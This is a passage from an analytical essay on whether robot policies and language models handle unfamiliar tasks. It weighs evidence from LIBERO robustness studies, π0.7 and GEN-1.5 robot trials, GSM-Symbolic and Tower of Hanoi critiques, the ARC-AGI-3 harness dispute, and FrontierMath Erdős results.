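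When only the camera moves, the bowl stays in place and the same reach still works. A policy that had memorised where to reach would therefore recover as well as one that understood the task, once its vision was repaired and it could recognise the scene, so recovery doesn't show whether a policy understood the task. Moving the object is more informative, because the old movement then fails.

Xiao and colleagues came closer to a test of this kind. They collected scenes in which all twelve models had failed every time. They then trained π0.5 on some of these scenes and on variations of them, such as ones with the target or a nearby object moved by one to five centimetres. Its success rose by 72 points on scenes they had kept out of training. However, there were only six such scenes for six abilities, so the reported gain of 83 points in spatial reasoning may come from a single scene.

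They also trained a separate copy of π0.5 on one of their combinations of changes. Its score under that combination rose by 32 points on 11 scenes it had not trained on, so what it learned in other scenes carried over to new ones. Training on the larger dataset from Fei and colleagues, which varied one thing at a time, raised the score by only 11 points. This suggests that the match between training and test matters more than the number of examples, as one would expect if the extra training helps by widening the range of situations the model has seen.

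These repairs are evidence that the models' weaknesses are not permanent. They are weaker evidence that the robots now understand their tasks, because in each case the researchers trained on the kind of change they later tested. Nobody in these studies showed that a policy trained on some kinds of change could cope with a quite different kind.

### Do real robots behave the same way?

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. Morgan and colleagues checked some of their simulated results on a real robot arm, using one ACT policy and five tasks, with 20 trials per task under each condition. Simulated success explained about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49), so it predicted exact scores poorly. It was better at predicting how much each change would reduce success. When scores were expressed as a share of success in the unchanged scene, the simulated and real results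 differed by an average of 12 percentage points.

The trials on real robots covered changes in colour, lighting and object size, and a missing instruction. They did not cover new camera positions, new starting poses or moved objects, the changes that caused the worst failures in simulation. The drop to zero that Zhou and colleagues reported therefore still needs confirmation on real robots.

In trials that Black and colleagues ran, robots using π0.5 seemed to cope better with unfamiliar homes than the models in the LIBERO studies did with changed tasks. The π0.5 robots had trained on data from many homes, whereas the LIBERO models had received their last round of training on a narrow set of nearly identical scenes. The home trials also gave credit for partial progress, while a LIBERO trial counts only as a success or a failure. The same family of models can therefore look brittle or adaptable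 depending on the data used in its last round of training.

The studies also didn't test how well people could operate the simulated arm through a blurred camera, with delayed commands or from an awkward starting pose. People would presumably cope easily with new wallpaper or a bowl moved 20 centimetres to the left, but they might do much worse with a five-step delay. Without human measurements, we can't say how much of each drop in the robots' performance reflects a gap between machines and people.

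*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) already reports a new model's results on the changes devised by Zhou and colleagues, with 200 trials for each suite and type of change. These tests improve on the standard score, but developers who know the changes in advance can train for them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The two readings predict different results when an object is placed further from its usual position than it ever was in training. Researchers could train a policy on a real robot with a bowl in many positions up to 20 centimetres from its usual place, then test it at 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres. If the policy has learned to find the bowl, it should do nearly as well at 40 centimetres as at 20. If training has only widened the range of positions it can handle, its success rate should fall soon after 20 centimetres. Researchers would need about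 200 trials at each distance to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence.

In half the trials, a cup should stand where the bowl usually does, and the instruction should ask for the cup. A policy that ignores the instruction would still try to find the bowl. A person should also operate the same arm through the same cameras, to show whether the far positions are awkward to reach even under human control.

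A second experiment could leave one kind of change out of training. For example, the researchers could vary the camera, the lighting and the position of the bowl, but always start the arm in the same pose. If the policy then performed better from a new starting pose than a policy trained without any variation, the benefits of varied training would extend beyond the kinds of change it had practiced.

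## Whether robots can do tasks they were not trained on

That last experiment left one kind of change out of training, but it still tested the policy on a familiar task. Tasks the policy was never taught are harder, and few working robots have to attempt them, because developers usually teach robots one task at a time.

### Skills bought one at a time

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympics", the list of 15 household tasks that Brooks cited. The tasks include opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Three and a half months after Holson published the list, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of the 15.

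Physical Intelligence achieved this by fine-tuning its latest model on demonstrations of the tasks. Training for turning a sock inside out took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. Even after fine-tuning, the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts, and on almost all the tasks they took four to ten times as long as a person.

So none of the ten tasks was new to the robots by the time of the test. The result shows how little training a robot needs to learn a task, not whether it can do one without training. "Ten out of 15" also counts a task as done even if the robot succeeds only some of the time, which is a lower standard than people usually apply when they say they can do something.

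Holson published a harder list in January 2026. It includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it, as well as two longer chores of up to five minutes each, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of these tasks. The closest result since then is probably Figure's claim that its humanoids made beds in unfamiliar homes, but those robots failed to finish nearly half of their trials.

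Longer chores also require a robot to remember what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's most recent model could remember up to 15 minutes by compressing its observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, isn't worried about this. He thinks robot companies should build skills that last five or ten minutes and leave the long-range planning to general-purpose AI companies. Understanding AI doubts that skills and planning can be separated so cleanly, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan, as when a cook finds the oil bottle empty.

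Some robots need new training for much smaller changes. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a Galbot robot took boxes off a shelf and dropped them down a chute. Every time the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up. A new object is only the second rung of the ladder. This retraining also limits where such a robot makes economic sense, because conventional automation already does most of the jobs that would justify so much effort on a single task.

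Teaching a robot a new task is taking less effort, though. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that outside developers could train and run the company's latest models over the internet. The company's early partners all worked in much the same way, collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One of them, Almond, had a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of spacers after four days. The announcement gives no success rates, but if four days is typical, teaching a new skill now takes much less work, although customers still have to do that work for each skill.

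### How π0.7 learns from good and bad examples

Physical Intelligence tried to avoid this routine with π0.7, released in April 2026. Ai and colleagues wanted a single model that could do the tasks it was trained on without fine-tuning, as well as some tasks that nobody had demonstrated.

The model has about five billion parameters. Most belong to a vision-language model, and 860 million belong to the action expert that produces the movements. A memory component compresses up to six earlier camera frames, taken a second apart. A planner and an image generator can run alongside the model. The image generator, which the researchers call a world model, draws what the robot's cameras should show a few moments later. A picture can show details that an instruction like "Open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

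The training data is unusually mixed. Alongside good demonstrations and videos of people, it includes clumsy demonstrations, outright failures and recordings of earlier models at work. Plain imitation would copy the failures too. If q stands for the quality of a recording, a policy trained on everything learns

p(movement | scene) = Σ p(q | scene) × p(movement | scene, q)

where the sum runs over all the quality levels. In words, it learns a blend of good and bad behaviour, in whatever proportion the recordings contain them. If people fumbled the vegetable peeler in 60% of the recordings, the policy would learn to fumble it about 60% of the time.

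Ai and colleagues therefore labeled the recordings by quality of performance, so that the network could learn what each level looks like. When they use the network, they request only the highest level.

| Part of the prompt | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Step | A description, such as "pick up the peeler" | Supplied by the planner or a person |
| Speed | How long the recording lasted | Faster than about 85% of the recordings |
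| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether this part of the recording contains an error | Always "false" |
| Control mode | Whether commands set the joints or the gripper's position | Chosen for the task |
| Picture of the next goal | A later frame from the recording, or a generated picture | Optional, and redrawn at least every four seconds |

Training randomly omits most of these parts, so the model also learns to work without them. The researchers use this to strengthen the labels on tasks that need dexterity. At each stage of refining a movement, the network computes the correction it would make with the labels, c, and the one it would make without them, u. It then applies

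c + β(c − u)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2, which exaggerates whatever difference the labels make.

To test whether the labels help, the team trained laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its recordings and on all of them, each time with and without labels. Adding the poorer recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell. This matters for the data view because robots that collect data while they work will record many failures.

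On tasks in its training data, π0.7 roughly matched specialist models that the company had tuned separately for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It also matched specialists on some of Holson's challenges, including the peanut butter sandwich. This is useful because one model can now replace several. But π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of the specialists. The researchers say it works "out of the box", meaning that it needed no fine-tuning, but these tasks were not new to it.

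### A familiar task in an unfamiliar body

The best-measured test of novelty involved folding a T-shirt. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data with a pair of light arms. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The company had recorded other tasks with the UR5e arms, but no laundry folding.

To find out how hard this was, Ai and colleagues recruited ten operators from the most experienced 2% of the company's staff, with an average of 375 hours of practice. They knew the lighter robot well but had never folded a shirt with the heavy one. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80% with the help of generated pictures of its next goal.

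The human operators made only 30 attempts, so a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 92%. The true rates for the operators and the robot could therefore differ by ten points or more without the test revealing it. The operators would presumably also have improved with practice, whereas π0.7 would need more training. Each shirt started flat on the table, which removed the awkward step of getting it out of a basket.

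Still, the robot can't simply have replayed what it had seen. People controlling the light arms usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the heavy arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper straight down, which suits their position better. It also changed methods when a bagging task moved to a robot with greater reach. The original robot held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other, but π0.7 did the whole job with one arm.

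π0.7 was trained on shirt folding and on data from the heavy arms, but never on the heavy arms folding shirts, so this tests whether it can do a familiar task with a new body.

### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

π0.7 could also do some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a cafetière, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, against more than 90% on many familiar ones. By those figures, an unfamiliar task at least doubles the failure rate, but the robot still succeeds more often than not.

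Variety in the training data seems to account for some of this ability. The team trained one version of the model without the 20% of its robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did substantially worse on the unseen tasks. Variety also mattered more than the amount of data for π0.5 and its hundred homes.

In two other tests, the robot had to go against its training. In the company's recordings, people clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The testers told π0.7 to do the opposite. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had only recorded food being moved from fridge to microwave. A policy that had memorised what to do in each scene would get both wrong, as the policies in the LIBERO studies did when Fei and colleagues asked them for a different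 object. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models on both tasks, though it depended on the generated pictures for the fridge task. Reversing a familiar task is only modestly novel, but these results are good evidence that the robot was using its instructions.

In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, Levine says you can't just tell the robot to do a longer task, such as making toast, but it tends to work pretty well if a person talks it through the job step by step. Ai and colleagues call this coaching and used it to have the robot toast a bagel and load and unload an air fryer.

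The person coaching the robot then does most of the planning. The coach knows that the basket has to come out before the potato goes in, and notices when a step has failed. The robot has to work out what "open the air fryer" means for an appliance it hasn't used, and find the right movements. After several coached attempts, the researchers trained the planner on the coach's instructions. The robot could then do the task about as well alone as with a coach. Its training now covered the order of the steps, but no one had demonstrated the movements.

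The air fryer became the best-known case, partly because of two numbers. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told TechCrunch that an early experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after she and her colleagues spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task to the model. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) instead reports 5% without instructions and 95% with human guidance. Shi's account is the better evidence, but neither figure appears in the text of the paper, and neither article gives the number of attempts. On its website, the company says only that with a plain instruction the robot did part of the task after a few false starts, as Ai and colleagues show in a video.

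If Shi's numbers are right, the robot already had the skills and failed because of how the request was worded. It would still be unreliable in practice, because an owner can't be expected to spend half an hour finding the right words. The 95% figure is probably too high as well, because people who keep rewording an instruction until the robot succeeds are fitting the instruction to that task. Trying the final wording on a different model of air fryer would show how much of the gain carries over.

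### Was the air fryer really new?

After a lot of searching, Ai and colleagues found a few related recordings in the training data. In two of them, a robot in a home pushed an air fryer's basket shut. Others came from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, and showed a different kind of arm, a Franka. The researchers considered all of these quite different from what π0.7 did with the sweet potato.

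The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID clip, the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task as putting in a sweet potato. The article compares this to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text and a model may be recalling the answer.

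The scoring rules make the criticism stronger, because every scored step closely resembled something in the training data. A robot earned one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, and nothing for cooking the potato. The DROID clip shows a robot opening an air fryer and putting something in, and the home recordings show an air fryer being closed. Picking up a potato is much like picking up any other small object.

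But π0.7 could not have succeeded by copying the clip, because a Franka arm's movements would be wrong for a mobile robot with two different arms and different cameras, handling a different object. At most, the clip could have taught it what people do with air fryers, and it still had to generate its own movements.

Ai and colleagues concede that with so much training data, they can't say for certain which tasks the model has seen. The data may include related skills under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They write that the model may well be "remixing" things it has done elsewhere, but argue that this is the essence of compositional generalisation.

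Robots that could remix what they had learned would be commercially valuable because they would need far fewer demonstrations. Suppose a company wants robots with 5 kinds of body to perform 20 actions on 100 kinds of object, which makes 10,000 combinations. If each combination needed eight hours of demonstrations, the company would have to record 80,000 hours. If the robots could remix perfectly, they would need to see each action, object and body only once, so 100 well-chosen combinations, or 800 hours, could be enough. Doubling the number of actions, objects and bodies would then double the recording but multiply the possible tasks by eight. This would fit Levine's claim, in BusinessGhana's report, that once a model starts to remix, its abilities grow faster than its data. The report gives no measurements to support that claim.

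However, remixing can't produce a skill, such as peeling, if no recording shows anything like it. The two sides mostly agree about what happened with the air fryer. The useful question is how much a new task can differ from the recorded ones before the robot fails, and one example can't answer it. Even Shi, who helped build the model, says it is very hard to know where its knowledge comes from, or where it will succeed or fail. Her colleague Ashwin Balakrishna bought a set of gears at random, asked the robot to turn one and was surprised when it did.

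### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes another way to get a robot to do a new task. A person demonstrates the task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, instead of explaining it.

GEN-1.5 works from a running record of the last 30 seconds of video, movements and other sensor readings. The operator inserts a recorded demonstration of the task into this record, and the model continues as though the demonstration had just happened. Its parameters don't change. Language models do something similar when a user gives an example question and answer before asking a new question. Generalist says it didn't train the model to do this and doesn't know why it works. One possibility is that people at work often repeat actions, such as tightening one screw after another, so a model trained to predict what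 comes next may learn to continue whatever it has just seen.

Across ten short tasks, such as opening zips, unscrewing jars and taking money out of a wallet, the company reports these results.

| Preparation for each task | Average success |
|---|---|
| One demonstration, no training | 59% |
| Ten training steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) | 83% |

Earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands of training steps to learn a task. Ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist describes this as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", which is probably accurate, because a few seconds of video can show a robot which of its existing skills to use but can't teach it how hard to grip a jar.

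Jim Fan of Nvidia, who is cautiously optimistic, pointed out in 华尔街见闻's report that how impressive this is depends on how close the tasks are to the training data. If the model had already seen many similar zips and jars, learning from one example would be much less remarkable. Generalist acknowledges that the tasks are simple and that skills learned this way are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

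The company also gives no success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration, or with a demonstration of something else. This is a serious omission, because opening a closed jar is the obvious thing to do with it, and a robot may well try that without being shown. If it succeeded 50% of the time without a demonstration, the demonstration would have added only nine percentage points.

Some of the robots' improvisations are harder to explain as reminders of earlier training. Researchers gave one robot five minutes of demonstrations in which a person swept a block into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, which nobody had demonstrated. The company searched descriptions of 1,891,392 training scenes and found nothing that closely resembled this. In another test, the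 robot removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl before putting the block in. These are selected examples, with no count of how often the robot did something useless instead. They do show that it can sometimes pursue a task's goal in ways it wasn't shown, which a robot replaying its demonstrations could not do.

### What would count as a fair test?

Both companies ran their own tests. The team behind π0.7 compared the model mainly with the company's earlier ones and told TechCrunch that standardised benchmarks for robots don't really exist, which makes outside checks difficult. Newer claims also come from the companies themselves. Koetsier (2026), in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*, describes Natura-1, a model for robot hands that the company Nature Will released in October after training it on over a million hours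 of human experience. It is supposed to follow spoken-style instructions involving objects it has never encountered, but Koetsier gives no success rates and notes that big questions remain about them.

Outsiders have been able to test older models such as π0.5 because the company published them. Independent researchers could in principle test its latest models too, now that developers can use them over the internet, but they would still need a way to choose tasks that are really new to the models.

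Searching the training data helps, but it can miss relevant recordings. Generalist searched written descriptions, and a clip that shows an air fryer might be labelled "put the bottle away". A better check is to remove the related recordings, retrain the model and see what changes. If π0.7 could still load the air fryer without the DROID clip and the home recordings, the skill must have come from elsewhere. But retraining a large model to test the effect of three clips is expensive, and the remaining data might still include similar tasks that the search missed.

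It would be easier to invent the task after training has finished. An outside group could build a box that opens only when one gripper holds down a catch while the other slides the lid sideways. The robot could not have trained on recordings of this box, but it would still have encountered catches and sliding lids. The group should therefore build several boxes, from one with a single unusual feature to one that works unlike any product on sale. Measuring how much the success rate falls from box to box would reveal more about generalisation than arguing over whether one task was new.

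The choice of tasks matters as much as their novelty, because a company that picks its own can pick the ones that work. The outside group could list actions and objects, pair them up, discard the absurd pairs and draw tasks at random from the rest. It would need many tasks, because success rates can vary widely between them. When Nvidia trained its older GR00T N1.5 model on 50 synthetic recordings of each of eight new actions, success ranged from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button, with an average of 47%. With that much variation, an average over ten tasks could easily be off by 15 points. With 40 tasks, the margin would be about 7 points.

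The testers should also settle the wording of each instruction before the first attempt and report results separately for each level of help. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time with a plain instruction, 60% after one demonstration and 90% with a coach would have quite different practical uses at each level. To measure how much the right demonstration adds, the testers should include some trials with no demonstration and some with an irrelevant one.

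As with altered scenes, the group should also test the robot on similarly difficult tasks it was trained on, and have a person try the new tasks using the robot's arms and cameras.

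## Whether language models can reason about unfamiliar problems

Researchers have tested language models on many more unfamiliar problems than they have robots, because a problem for a language model only has to be written down, while a truly new task for a robot may require building a new object, such as a new kind of box. The early results persuaded many people that language models recall patterns and don't really reason.

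### Small kiwis and impossible crossings

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 questions from a popular test of school arithmetic into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers, making 50 versions of each. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed, although a pupil who can answer a question about 12 apples can usually answer it about 15 pears.

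A harder version added a clause that didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

Changing the numbers in a maths question can seem to affect models more than it does. A model that gets 95% of such questions right would usually score between 91% and 99% on a set of 100 by chance alone, and some numbers make the arithmetic harder. Chance can't explain a 65% drop when questions include a useless fact, such as that some of the kiwis being counted are small. But school exams rarely include useless facts, so some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too, and we would need their scores to know how large the gap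 between pupils and models is.

Later models still have some of this weakness, as Nezhurina et al. found with reasoning models and Rabanser and colleagues with agents.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple study that Marcus cited for the Tower of Hanoi, also used three other puzzles. One was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding discs or people, without changing its rules. Ordinary language models often did better than reasoning models on the easiest versions. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, and neither kind solved any of the hardest. As the reasoning models approached that point, they also began to write less, even though the puzzles were getting harder.

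Critics soon found a serious flaw in the study. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, so models had been marked wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. The Apple researchers replied that the models had already failed with far fewer pairs, where solutions exist. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with only solvable cases and found that models could get more than 100 pairs across. These large cases are easier than they look, because groups that size can cross only in a boat for four or more, where repeating a short pattern is enough, while getting three pairs across in a boat for two takes more careful thought.

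The other main objection was that the full answers were too long for the models to give. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, too many to write out within the study's output limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that would print the moves, and they nearly always got it right. However, these were preliminary tests, and the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times. The limit also can't explain the failures at eight discs, since 255 moves fit easily. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* asked for only a few moves at a time, and the models still struggled at around eight discs.

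The Apple researchers had also found that giving a model the solution procedure didn't help. Critics suggested that this was true only of such a famous puzzle, so the researchers tried Checker Jumping, a less familiar one in which counters of two colours swap places along a row. Checker Jumping takes fewer moves, but providing the procedure again made no meaningful difference.

Some of the reported failures were caused by the test. The real ones were mostly mistakes in long sequences of steps, which is closer to unreliability than to trouble with novelty. Both studies also tested models that are now at least a year and a half old. To find out whether a current model can handle a new problem, testers need problems whose solutions it can't have seen.

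### Games without instructions

Chollet's test, ARC, began as a set of static visual puzzles. The version released in March 2026 consists of 135 small games played on a grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, the player gets no instructions and is not told the objective. It has to try actions, see what changes, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new rules.

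ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. Every game was solved by some participants, but not necessarily by all of them.

The score depends on how efficiently the player learns as well as on whether it finishes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a completed level at launch was

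(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needed 100 actions where that person needed 10 would therefore score 1%, and even one that needed only half as many again would score 44%. Thinking between moves cost nothing. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

A score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a model failed half the games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

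When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37%. The paper's April revision put the top score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The scoring has changed a little since launch. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another system for playing the games, describes a bonus that lets a level score up to 115%, and by September ARC Prize was comparing Astra with the median successful player rather than the second-best. These changes make it harder to compare the March and September results exactly, but they are far too small to explain the improvement.

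### Why one model got two scores

Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model each new frame, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier game the model can still see.

In July, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it ("compaction"). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

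ARC Prize now reports two results for each model, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games, at several settings for how much the model reasons.

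| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, how much Astra reasoned made little difference to its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning set to "none", the model beat its best Standard score by 34 points. If that setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, much of the gain must come from how the adapter handles the record of the game.

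ARC Prize thinks a machine with general intelligence should manage under the Standard conditions, and that these conditions allow a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI thinks tests should use the settings its customers use. Chollet's position is in between. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer if the company reports them, but rejects any harness that is built for the test or contains knowledge of it.

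An earlier experiment shows why he draws the line there. With a harness that people had built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had done the learning. Astra's adapter contains nothing about the games, and a person playing them can remember why she made her last move. The 99.9% is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules. The 62.7% shows that this ability depends heavily on how the surrounding software handles memory. It is also the right figure to compare with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, although many reports used the 99.9% instead.

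Results reported in December follow the same pattern. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports Standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With their makers' adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%. Faisal writes for a small technology site, so these figures need confirmation.

### How new were the games?

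Astra had not seen the unpublished games, but companies have known what this type of game looks like since at least March. They could have trained their models on thousands of similar ones.

Opus 5's results offer some evidence that models reason better about familiar kinds of puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models, but it was statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit a model trained on this type of interactive puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic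 used.

Even so, Astra did more than repeat stored solutions. It wrote notes in a shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols' movements. It checked its predictions against what happened.

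Astra wrote its own rules, which is awkward for Marcus, who expects neural networks to need explicit rules, usually written by people, before they can deal with novelty. He could reply that he has always recommended networks that use symbols and programs. But if the network can produce the rules for each new game itself, needing them is much less of a limitation than it seemed in 2025.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the benchmark's games the lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If that is right, a model that can't play them will probably struggle with new situations elsewhere, but one that can play them may still struggle. ARC Prize makes the latter point about Astra, which it does not consider generally intelligent. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a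 definite goal, which is rarely true of everyday settings such as kitchens.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test of whether models can handle unfamiliar problems, because there is no published answer to remember. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test made from 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. One is the conjecture that every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners all the same distance from it.

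Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program checks every step. They get a library of papers and some mathematical software, but no internet access or human help. In the main run, each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

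Astra's two solutions are much stronger evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems than a high score on a school test would be. Nobody had a solution to either problem in August, so the model could not have learned one from its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and on a first look they think Astra's six solutions to one of the problems contain three distinct arguments.

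These extra attempts also give some idea of Astra's reliability.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 of the other 63 | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved two problems on every attempt, three on some attempts, and the rest on none. As in METR's data on software tasks, success depended much more on the problem than on luck. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

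However, an answer can be new without containing a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to recognize that this is what happened. Astra probably recombined what mathematicians had already written, but mathematicians do that too, and Bloom had picked problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal.

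The low score may also understate what Astra can do. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to put it into Lean, because Lean's library lacks many standard results. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Models do far better on more ordinary research problems that they can answer in prose. In October, First Proof (2026), a project run with mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. Wrong answers lost points, to encourage the systems to skip problems they couldn't solve. Astra solved seven problems by itself, and ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine. The experts judged that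 only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. This is rapid progress, but it doesn't mean a model now solves a quarter of such problems. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's point that announcements of this kind report successes and leave out failures.

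### Why mathematics may be a special case

A proof checker makes an unreliable reasoner much more useful. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one try out of 100. If it makes 300 independent tries and the checker rejects every invalid proof, it has a 95% chance of producing a correct one. Without a checker, somebody would have to pick one of the 300 tries and would usually pick a wrong one.

Automatic checking also helps during training, because developers can reward a model for correct answers without paying an expert to read each one. This is harder with a business plan or a diagnosis, where the right answer may be disputed or take years to emerge. METR's November results fit this explanation, since models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

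Mathematicians also gave the models complete questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much research, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Their test doesn't measure the ability to find questions. Everyday requests can also be poorly defined, as when someone asks for help because "the kitchen smells odd".

Failed attempts at a proof also use up only time and computing, whereas a robot that tries 300 ways of lifting a full glass may break many glasses. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that a language model can solve some new problems, but weaker evidence that it can reliably solve them on the first try.

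### Does the reasoning carry over to a robot?

Some of the reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 is spatial. *DiG-bench* (2026), a separate test of whether models can discover the rules of games, re-created five of the ARC games as short strings of text. The text versions couldn't reproduce the games' logic exactly, because some of it depended on the layout of the grid. Astra's success might therefore suggest that language models are ready to plan for a robot.

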